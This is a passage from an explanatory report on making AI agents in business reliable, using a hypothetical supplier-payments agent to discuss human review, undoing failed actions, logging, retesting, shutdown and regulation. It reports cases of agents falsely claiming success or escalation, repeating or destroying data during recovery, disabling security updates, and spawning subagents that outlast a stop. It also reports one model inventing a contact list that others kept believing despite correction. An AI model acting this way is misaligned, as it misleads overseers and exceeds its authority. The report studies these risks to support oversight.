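Figures based on actual test results are similarly high. Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* uses Chatrath and colleagues' hospital cases, on which the best of the 16 systems in their study got 76.1% right. It calculates how many cases must go to a person for 85% of the final answers to be correct, if the cases in which the agent is least confident go first. The three cheapest systems overall needed a person for 33–36% of cases, and three Gemini models needed one for every case. With reviews at $25 each, Claude Sonnet 5 cost $9.72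 per case, of which 92 cents went to running the agent and the rest, about 90%, to human review.

### How carefully people review

Evidence from coding agents suggests that a clerk may not recognise a wrong invoice, although the workload calculation assumes they will. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To investigate further, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

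Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects. Still, reports from practice are consistent with the figures. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because people had switched the prompts off.

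If the company's clerks recognised only 13.6% of the errors they received, they would stop about four of the 28, and 36 of the day's 40 wrong payments would still go out. Lowering the threshold could make this worse by lengthening the queue. Clerks checking invoices may do much better than testers reading commands, but the company can't know without measuring. It can do so by adding a few invoices with known errors to the queue each week and having the gate block those payments whatever the clerk decides.

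Anthropic's experiment doesn't separate habit from deference, in which a reviewer assumes the machine is right. To test for deference, the company could give two groups of clerks the same invoices and hide the agent's proposal from one group. If the clerks who see the proposal miss more errors, they are relying on it too much.

People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Part of the difference may be that plans give people more to disagree with. Even so, the payments company could ask a clerk once whether a supplier's new account is genuine, instead of once for each of the supplier's six waiting invoices. It can also stop asking about harmless steps. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts after letting Claude Code act freely inside an isolated area, according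 to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

### What a reviewer needs to see

The same paper finds that most approval prompts in use are a single-line raw command, from which a reviewer can't judge the effect of an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a plain-language summary, whether the action is reversible, and the background to the request, and letting the reviewer approve, reject or modify the action. For a payment to Northgate Packaging, the screen might show the following.

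| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Pay $4,800 to the account ending 2207 for invoice 4471 |
| Conflicting records | The register has shown 2207 since Monday; the last 14 payments went to 9015 |
| Rule at issue | A clerk must confirm a changed account by telephone |
| Can the company undo it? | Only until the bank sends the money at 4 p.m. |
| Time to decide | Payment is due on Friday |

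The gate should fill in this screen from the records, because the agent's description of a case may leave out the fact that matters. The agent's explanation can appear underneath, for the clerk to read after comparing the two account numbers.

Reviewers also need enough time. A clerk who spends a full seven-hour day on the 126 cases has 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each, which is too little time to call many suppliers. If the company can't provide more clerks, it should openly raise the threshold and accept that more errors will be missed. A rushed clerk will miss errors anyway, without anyone having decided to accept them.

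How the person replies also matters. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 19 people answered a planning agent's questions. After the agent had proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A clerk who only presses "reject" also leaves out the correction, so the agent may try another wrong account. The screen should therefore have the clerk enter the correct account or decide whether to pay at all.

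### While the case waits

A waiting agent doesn't have to stop work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several purchasing agents that share one manager's attention. While its question waits, an agent can compare prices or keep searching old orders for the answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds one. The chance that the next search succeeds after k failed searches is

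q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose the records contain the answer with probability p = 60% and, if they do, each search finds it with probability α = 50%. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures the fourth has only an 8% chance, so it soon becomes better to ask the manager. An agent with plenty of other work may gain from asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer.

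Wang and colleagues also show that no ranking based on each task alone gives the best order for answering questions, because every answer delays the others. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, accounting for these delays reduced the average cost by 18–31% compared with common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that all answers are correct, which real managers can't guarantee.

The payment has to wait until someone decides, and silence should never count as approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pause if nobody responds. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar default for Claude Code, which, when running unattended, refuses any action that needs approval unless the company has already allowed it. If the agent may hold an invoice for at most three days, the case should pass to a second named person well before that limit. When a clerk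 approves the payment, the gate should read the records again before paying, because the bank details may have changed since the clerk saw them.

Each handover needs its own record. In 17.8% of Liu and colleagues' tests that called for restraint, the agent took no harmful action but also didn't refuse or ask, so a user might not have known that the task had stalled. An agent may also report a handover that never happened. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the system rejects all three steps of an escalation, and the agent fails if it reports that it escalated the ticket. To avoid relying on the agent's report, the payments company can have the gate create the review case and alert a manager if no clerk has opened it within an hour.

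## Checking, undoing and re-approving an agent's work after launch

Some errors will get past the gate, the clerks and the agent's own questions. The company then has to find and repair them, often in several systems at once.

### Why separate systems can't cancel a change together

Closely integrated databases can use a method called two-phase commit. A coordinating program first sends each system a request to prepare its change. The system checks the change, locks the affected records and confirms that it will finish when instructed. The coordinator then instructs every system to complete its change if all have confirmed, or to cancel if any has rejected the request.

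For the payments agent, the bank would have to keep the company's account locked until the accounting system replied. Banks and software vendors rarely give a customer's program that much power over their records. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) add in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that such transactions can cause severe slowdowns when they last a long time or many run at once. An agent's task may last days if it has to wait for a supplier's answer.

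Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed another method for long transactions within a database. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ. Each takes effect immediately, and other users can work on the database between them. Each also has a compensating transaction, C, that reverses its effect. If the step after Tⱼ fails, the full sequence becomes

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

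Either all the steps finish, or compensating transactions amend the partial work. These transactions may not undo every effect, because other people may already have read or used the changed records.

### Reversing a failed payment

Suppose a supplier, Northgate Packaging, changes banks. A clerk approves the new account number, and the agent updates the supplier record. It then posts Northgate's invoice for $4,800, emails Northgate that the money is on its way, and requests the payment. The bank rejects the request because the account number has a wrong digit. The company can reverse the work in this order.

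| Original step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Request the payment | None, once the bank's records confirm the rejection | The rejected request |
| Email the supplier | Send a correction | Northgate has read the first email |
| Post the invoice | Post a reversing entry | Both entries stay in the accounts |
| Update the supplier record | Restore the old account number | The record's change history |

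The order matters because if the company restored Northgate's old account number first, the invoice would still be due, and another run of the agent could try to pay it to that account.

A settled payment is harder to reverse than a rejected one because the company can only ask the supplier for a refund, and the supplier may refuse. *NaSh* (2025) notes that some services allow an undo only for a limited time, others undo the action but keep the payment, and others offer no undo.

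Sometimes it's better to correct the error and finish the task than to reverse everything. The company still owes Northgate $4,800, so a clerk might leave the invoice posted, correct the digit and pay again. The company should decide in advance which failures to reverse and which to fix this way.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent or person undoing the change must already have the right to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email always fails the last condition.

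Even a private record can be hard to restore. If a colleague corrected Northgate's telephone number after the agent's update, restoring a saved copy of the whole record would erase the correction. Later edits were lost this way in Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files. Merging kept a colleague's later edits when they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In the supplier record, the company should restore only the account number, and only if nobody has changed it since the agent's update.

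Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 matched the review, so they can't replace the company's own list of actions.

### How well agents recover

Agents often make matters worse when they try to recover from a failure. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after changing some records. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries did harm. Of the 30 harmful recoveries they confirmed, 20 repeated an earlier action, and the rest deleted the user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. The agent had not repaired the damage by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases. Most of the models were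 old or small, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from a simulated shopping application.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks with instructions to do everything exactly once. When a service had completed an action but its reply was lost, the six leading models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked the records first. When the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Across the whole study, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

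The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. The service carries out each labelled request once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li made every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Waiting before checking worked less well when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours. With waits of up to an hour, agents did everything exactly once in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. With keys and software that attached them automatically, the success rate was 94% and the average time was 1.5 minutes.

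The key has to stay the same when the agent retries. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model that chose its own keys often made a new one for the same action, which defeated the protection. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the time period. A retry with slightly different details, or in the next time period, would still get a new key. For payments, the gate could build the key from the supplier, the invoice number and the instalment number, so that rewording the request doesn't change the key.

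Keys also work only if the service recognises them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but recovered from a lost reply in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Adding keys raised recovery to 100% for subscription renewals and wire transfers. But only three of the 12 test tasks used a service that recognised keys, so the share of all runs with a duplicate fell only from 53% to 45%. Before connecting an agent to a bank, the company should ask whether the bank recognises keys and how long it remembers them.

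Perera and colleagues have also built saga-like recovery into agent software. Their system logs every tool request and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". To undo work, it runs the reversing tools, starting with the most recent action. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. Their system cancelled the first two bookings in two of three runs, while ordinary agents never did. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to expect that a better model alone will reverse its earlier actions when a task fails.

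Their system also treats a tool with no known reversal as if it had no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that prints text on a screen but wrong for one that sends email. The payments company should instead pass such cases to a clerk.

Another approach is to delay actions that are hard to undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies an agent's changes to a temporary copy of the records and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. When the task is complete, the software checks everything together, then releases or discards it. In 45 workflows designed to end in a policy violation, ordinary execution let all 45 violations through, existing types of defence stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all of them. This approach doesn't make a payment easier to reverse once it has been released, but the payments company could also use it to hold the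 email to Northgate until the bank had accepted the payment.

*Atomix* (2026) combines retries, compensation and protection against duplicates. When 30% of tool requests failed, its agents completed 57% of 30 retail tasks without leaving stray changes, compared with 0–7% for a plain saga and several other methods.

Few products seem to offer anything similar. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) found compensation in only two of 38 agent systems used in practice, although 34 had some form of rollback. A buyer should ask what a vendor's rollback covers, because software can always restore an agent's own context but can reverse only some of its changes to the outside world (*Revisable by Design*, 2026).

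### Checking finished work

The quickest check is to read the record back. After each payment, a separate program retrieves the payment record from the bank and compares its amount, account and invoice number with the approved request. Some systems take a minute or more to show new records, so the program should check again after the known delay. In Li's tests, agents that checked the records before retrying after a lost reply still duplicated 13.4% of actions when the records lagged, compared with 0.8% when the records were current.

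Daily reconciliation compares all the records in one system with those in another. Each payment at the bank should match one approved invoice, and each invoice marked as paid should match one payment or an agreed set of part payments. Comparing only daily totals is not enough, because a $500 overpayment can cancel out a $500 underpayment. Matching individual items would find a payment missing from the accounting system before another run paid the invoice again.

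Trofimov and Novikov's results support comparing the records with what the task required. A rule that checked only for repeated requests found 75% of duplicates but just 41% of all harm. Reconciliation will also miss the error if the agent chose the wrong Northgate at the start, because the bank records and the accounts will both show the wrong supplier.

To find such errors, someone has to compare finished cases with the original emails and orders. Suppose a clerk checks 50 invoices a day, chosen at random from those the agent reported as finished. As with test runs, the chance that the clerk sees no error in d days depends on the error rate p:

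(1 − p)⁵⁰ᵈ

The table assumes 2,000 finished invoices a day and a clerk who recognises every error.

| Error rate | Wrong invoices | Average wait for the first sighting | Wait for a 95% chance of a sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 a day | 2 working days | 6 working days |
| 0.1% | 2 a day | 20 working days | 60 working days |
| 0.01% | 1 a week | 200 working days | 600 working days |

An error that affects one invoice in 10,000 could therefore go unseen for more than two years. In every row, the agent gets about 40 invoices wrong before the clerk sees one, because the clerk checks one invoice in 40. The wait halves if the clerk checks twice as many invoices, and doubles if the clerk recognises only half the errors.

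The company can find errors sooner by using part of the sample for risky cases. Suppose both of the day's errors fall among 100 invoices with conflicting records. If the clerk checks 25 of those each day, the time needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error falls from 60 days to six. The other 25 checks should stay random, to find errors nobody expected.

The earlier $200,000 limit on losses from new and changed accounts holds only if the company finds a wrong payment within two days. Random sampling might not catch it in time, but the agent is allowed to make only 20 such payments a day, so clerks can check them all.

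### What to log

After an error, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Running the agent again may produce different actions, so the log has to contain what the model received and what the software did with its output.

| What to record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Did other runs use the same model? |
| Full instructions and tool descriptions | Which rules did the model receive? |
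| Contents of every record read | Did the register already hold the wrong account? |
| Every request and reply, with times and keys | Which changes took effect, and in what order? |
| Identity and access rights used | Which agent acted, and for whom? |
| Gate decisions and approvals | Who approved the payment, and what did they see? |

The log needs to include a copy of what the agent read in the supplier's record, not just a link, because someone may edit the record later. These copies include bank details, so the company should also restrict who can read the log.

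The software should write an entry before it sends a request and complete the entry when the reply arrives, as Perera and colleagues' system does. After a crash, an incomplete entry shows which request to look up at the bank.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If a company discovers that a supplier's letter changing its bank details was forged, it can then list every payment that relied on it.

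*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and published, is the most detailed official guidance on logging for groups of agents. It recommends giving every running copy of an agent a separate identity and logging how each agent interpreted the information it received. These interpretations can provide clues to a mistake, but they don't prove its cause.

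### When to test again

An approval should list the model version, tools, access rights and policies that the tests covered. The gate can compare these with the current set-up and lower the agent's limits if anything differs. How much to retest depends on the change.

| Change | Why the old results may not apply | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may fail tasks that the old one always passed | The whole test set, compared task by task |
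| Changed tool | A field, default value or error message may differ | Every task that uses the tool, with fault tests |
| New system or permission | It adds lookalike records and risky combinations of rights | The access script, and tasks that span old and new systems |
| Changed policy | Some expected answers are now wrong | Affected tasks, after a clerk has revised the answers |
| Incident | The test set probably lacked a case like it | The new case and close variants, many times each |

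The company won't hear about every change. To catch unannounced ones, each morning it can run 30 test tasks that the agent has always passed. If an update makes the agent fail these tasks 10% of the time, there is a 96% chance of at least one failure in the 30 runs. A single failure may be chance, so the tester should repeat that task before suspending the agent.

### Releasing a new version in stages

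A new version can pass the tests and still fail on live invoices, so the company should introduce it gradually. At first, the new version only proposes payments for the invoices the old one handles, and clerks review any differences between the two versions' results. It might then process 5% of invoices, then 25%, and finally all of them.

At the 5% stage, the new version handles 100 invoices a day. After three days without an error, its error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. Some errors take weeks to appear, because a supplier may not complain until a payment is overdue. The company should therefore base the length of each stage on both the number of invoices and how long errors take to appear.

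Assigning whole suppliers to the new version is safer than assigning individual invoices, because otherwise one version might pay an invoice while the other answers the supplier's reminder about it. The company should keep the old version ready and check that the provider does not plan to retire the model it uses. Going back to the old version stops new errors from the update but doesn't reverse payments already made, so someone has to find any mistaken ones in the log.

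### Stopping an agent safely

The simplest way to stop an agent is to cancel its credentials. But if the agent has posted an invoice and not yet paid it, it can then no longer pay or reverse the invoice, so an orderly stop takes several steps.

1. The software stops giving the agent new cases, and the gate blocks new payments.
2. The agent finishes any step it has begun, up to a short time limit.
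3. A separate program, with its own identity, reads the log and checks each open case at the bank and in the accounts.
4. That program reverses or completes the cases that have a fixed procedure and sends the rest to a clerk.
5. The company cancels the agent's credentials.

In an emergency, such as an attacker controlling the agent, the company should cancel the credentials first and then have clerks repair the open cases. However the agent is stopped, scheduled payments will still go out unless someone cancels them at the bank. A request that timed out just before the stop may also take effect later, so the program should check the bank again after an hour and the next morning.

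Agents can start other agents, which may keep running after the first one stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal down to all of these agents and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. They also recommend giving reviewers the authority to pause work, withdraw access to tools and switch to manual operation.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restarted from a saved checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the system has recorded which ones already happened. The company should practise the whole procedure on the isolated copy, stopping the agent at different points and checking the final records.

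### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the company divides the payments job between two agents. The invoice agent matches invoices to orders and marks each match as "approved". The payment agent pays approved invoices, but in its own tests "approved" meant that a manager had signed off. Both agents pass every test, yet together they pay invoices that no manager has seen. Multiplying the agents' success rates would not predict this failure, because each agent did its own job correctly.

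Reid and colleagues describe a similar failure in travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes an accurate one-sentence summary to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would prompt the booking agent to ask. A form would not have prevented the payment error, because one agent would have entered "approved" and the other would have read it without either noticing that they meant different things by it. The company also needs a written definition of each field.

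A false statement can also spread through shared files. In 2025, four agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file as evidence that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error.

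Reid and colleagues recommend testing the connected agents as one system, over many rounds, and adding faults where one agent passes work to another. They suggest starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions. The payments company could give the first agent an invoice that no manager has approved and check whether any money leaves the simulated bank.

When a company's agent works with a supplier's agent, the company can't inspect the supplier's agent or include it in a test without the supplier's cooperation. It also needs that cooperation to undo a mistake. In one of the report's examples, a buyer mistakenly authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's agent has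 done nothing wrong, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

Rechecking the limit just before the purchase would have prevented this. The report also suggests that both agents confirm the terms in a structured form before committing and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents from different departments on purpose, but their agents can interact through shared documents, calendars and inboxes. The payments agent may already be answering emails that a supplier's agent wrote, even if neither company planned it.

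## What regulators, auditors and customers can reasonably require

A company that has tested its agent, limited the agent's authority and planned for recovery still has to convince outsiders, such as a regulator, an auditor or a supplier waiting to be paid. Official bodies have published plenty of advice, but so far few binding rules specific to agents.

### Official advice

The joint guidance of May 2026, from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies, sorts the risks of agents into five kinds.

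| Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An email assistant can write to anyone's inbox |
| Design and configuration | An outdated list of permitted commands lets an agent do more than intended |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent invents a fact, and other agents treat it as true |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment approval, and nobody can tell which one caused the error |

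The agencies advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. They suggest considering whether a repetitive process is needed, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent. Organisations should decide who owns the risk and who answers for errors, and a person should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it.

The agencies accept that identical prompts can lead an agent to take different actions. They say gaps in current test methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. Until those methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

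Some of the agencies' recommendations are harder to put into practice. One is to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, which a company that rents its model may see only in part. Another is to have redundant agents check each other's outputs, which helps less when the models make the same mistakes. The recommendations are not binding, and the agencies tell readers to get independent advice on their own circumstances.

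Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing the staff who use agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

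IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends that companies require human approval at important checkpoints and monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long each review takes. If a clerk approves every payment within two seconds, the company has a record of approvals but little oversight.

One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which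 include security changes.

The first group also includes requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access, but people will still know whatever they read in the meantime. An auditor should therefore ask how a company decided that an action was reversible.

The US standards agency NIST has a project on agent identity. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked companies how agents differ from other software and which standards could help manage their access. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, draws on the replies and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns that too many approval requests train people to click "allow".

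The agency followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and it plans formal publications. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's agent initiatives are not binding, but that its frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers require. A company may therefore first encounter these frameworks in a customer's contract.

### Binding rules

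The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its obligations depend on what a system is for. Its strictest general duties cover high-risk uses, including those listed in Annex III. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, gives employment screening, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as examples. The payments agent would probably fall outside these duties because paying suppliers is not on the list. A role-based agent can become subject to them without any change to its software, for example if a manager asks an agent that corrects personnel records to rank job applicants as well.

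Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

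A company can meet these duties even if its agent's behaviour varies. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. Neither article requires a system to be free of errors, but the Act does not specify what threshold is high enough.

As of December 2026, the Act's human oversight duties are law but don't yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

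The EU AI Act's transparency duties have generally applied since August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. If the payments agent writes to people at European suppliers, its developer must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that they cover agents and that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. For example, a company's applicant-screening agent would remain high-risk even if a manager approved each rejection.

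Financial firms have binding rules that apply to agents without naming them. FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA listed agents among emerging risks because they may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track and restrict what agents do, and where to involve a person. The report created no new duties, but the supervision rule applies whatever technology a firm uses. A firm can show that its supervision is reasonable without proving that no error will occur.

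### What a company can show

No company can show that it has tested every case, that its agent will behave identically tomorrow, or that no error will occur. An outsider who insists on any of these will get a refusal or a false assurance. But each demand reflects a reasonable concern, which the company can usually address with evidence.

| Demand | Feasible version | Evidence an auditor could inspect |
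|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible | A named owner who can stop the agent | The appointment, and the record of the last practice stop |
| We know what the agent can do | An inventory of every permitted action | The inventory compared with the permissions in each system |
| The agent can't overspend | Caps that software enforces outside the model | A refused test payment just above the cap |
| The agent has no unnecessary access | A review at every change and at fixed intervals | Results of the access script, and a list of rights removed |
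| Every case has been tested | Repeated tests on stated kinds of case, with an upper bound on the error rate | The tasks, all results, the sampling method and the model version |
| The agent always behaves the same way | The same correct final records in a stated share of repeated runs | Results for each task, including the failures |
| No error will occur | A maximum loss and a deadline for finding errors | The calculation, and the time taken to find past errors |
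| A person checks its work | Stated triggers and a maximum waiting time | Waiting times, and the share of planted errors that clerks caught |
| We will hear about failures | Incident reports by a fixed deadline | Reports compared with refunds, reversals and complaints |

A useful statement about testing specifies the kind of case, the number of runs and the model version. For example, the payments company might report that its agent made no wrong payments on 3,000 domestic invoices, chosen at random from the past six months. By the rule of three, its error rate on such invoices is probably below 0.1%. The company should add that the sample contained no foreign credit notes and that the result applies to the model version now in use. An auditor can check each part of this statement, unlike a claim that the agent is "99.9% accurate".

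The auditor also needs to see failed tests. If a company tests an agent with a 1% error rate on ten separate samples of 300 invoices, there is about a 40% chance that at least one sample will show no errors. The company could then publish that result without mentioning the failed tests. To prevent this, the company can register each test with the auditor before running it.

Demonstrations are better evidence than policy documents. An auditor can choose one payment from last month and ask the company to show who approved it, what the approver saw and which version of the agent proposed it. Judging by the EMA survey, many companies would have trouble doing this.

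A small supplier can ask for a person to contact, a deadline for correcting a wrong payment, and compensation for costs the error caused. It has little use for error bounds. A company that buys an agent from a vendor should ask for notice before the model changes, time to test the new version, and access to the logs after an incident.

Incident reports should include near misses, such as a payment to a fraudster that the gate blocked. Regulators should be careful about comparing companies by the number of reports, because a company that checks more invoices will find more errors. Penalising high counts would give companies a reason to check less.

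### Minimum reliability thresholds

Regulators or companies could go further and require an agent to reach a minimum level of reliability before deployment. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton propose such thresholds, with stricter ones for agents that have more autonomy. The payments agent would face a lower threshold if it could only propose payments than if it could make them.

Regulators, auditors and customers can reasonably require stricter limits for failures with worse consequences, an idea from safety engineering. In aviation, for example, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That figure doesn't transfer to payments. At 500,000 invoices a year, one error per billion invoices would mean one wrong payment every 2,000 years, which is stricter than any supplier needs. Aviation rules also require flight-critical software to run deterministically,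 which a company that rents its language model usually can't guarantee.

Suppose the payments company will accept $50,000 a year in losses from wrong payments. The error rate it can allow depends on how much each error costs.

| Cost of each wrong payment | Errors allowed a year | Allowed error rate | Test runs needed without a failure | Cost at 56 cents a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | $840 |
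| $500 | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | $8,400 |
| $5,000 | 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | $84,000 |

In the last row, a single round of testing costs more than the yearly loss the company is willing to accept. The company would do better to lower the payment cap, which reduces the reliability it has to prove. A single regulatory threshold for all payment agents would be too strict for some companies and too lenient for others.

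The choice of test tasks matters as much as the threshold. If repeated runs of a task always end the same way, an agent with a perfect score on the Princeton study's 26 airline tasks could still have an error rate of up to 11% on airline bookings. The score would also be weak evidence of how well the agent handles invoices.

The company's own invoices make more relevant test cases, but a company that picks them itself can leave out the hard ones. The auditor could instead choose the sample and keep it secret until the test, and an experienced clerk could decide the correct answers.

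A threshold also needs the right measure. The Princeton team's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is

1 − v × h

The score is 1 − vh, where v is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and h is the average harm in those tasks, from 0.25 for low harm to 1 for high harm. An agent that causes high harm on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that causes low harm on 4%. On 2,000 invoices a day, the first might send 20 payments to the wrong companies, while the second might enter 80 incorrect reference numbers. A single minimum score would treat them alike, so a regulator or company should set a separate limit on high-harm errors.

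Model updates are the biggest practical difficulty. Since an upgrade can break tasks the older version passed reliably, a pass should apply only to the version tested. The company could rerun 1,500 tests overnight after each update, but 150,000 would be too expensive for most companies. Unannounced updates could also make a certificate out of date without anyone knowing. A workable rule would be to reduce the agent's authority whenever its version changes or its daily test tasks start to fail, and restore it after a new pass.

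Thresholds are therefore most useful for frequent, moderately costly errors.

### Who answers when an agent errs

Existing cases suggest that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to an agent that sends a supplier false information.

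Contracts that software makes by mistake may also be binding. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange broke its contract with a trader by cancelling trades that a fault had let through at about 250 times the market price. The majority decided whether the trader had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by looking at what the trader's programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, because the program could only follow his instructions. That test is harder to apply to a role-based agent, whose developers may not know which terms it will accept.

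Vendors may share the liability. In 2024, a US federal judge allowed a job applicant's discrimination case against Workday to proceed, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers whose applicants it screened. "Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

A company's contract with its vendor usually determines which of them pays for a loss. Software vendors often cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the payments company pays $60,000 a year under such a contract, and the agent loses $200,000 in the two-day worst case. The company would bear at least $140,000 of the loss even if the vendor accepted fault. It would usually still owe the suppliers, because paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt to someone else. Before raising the agent's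 limits, the company should compare the possible loss with the vendor's cap and its own insurance.

### Liability, certification, bans or existing rules

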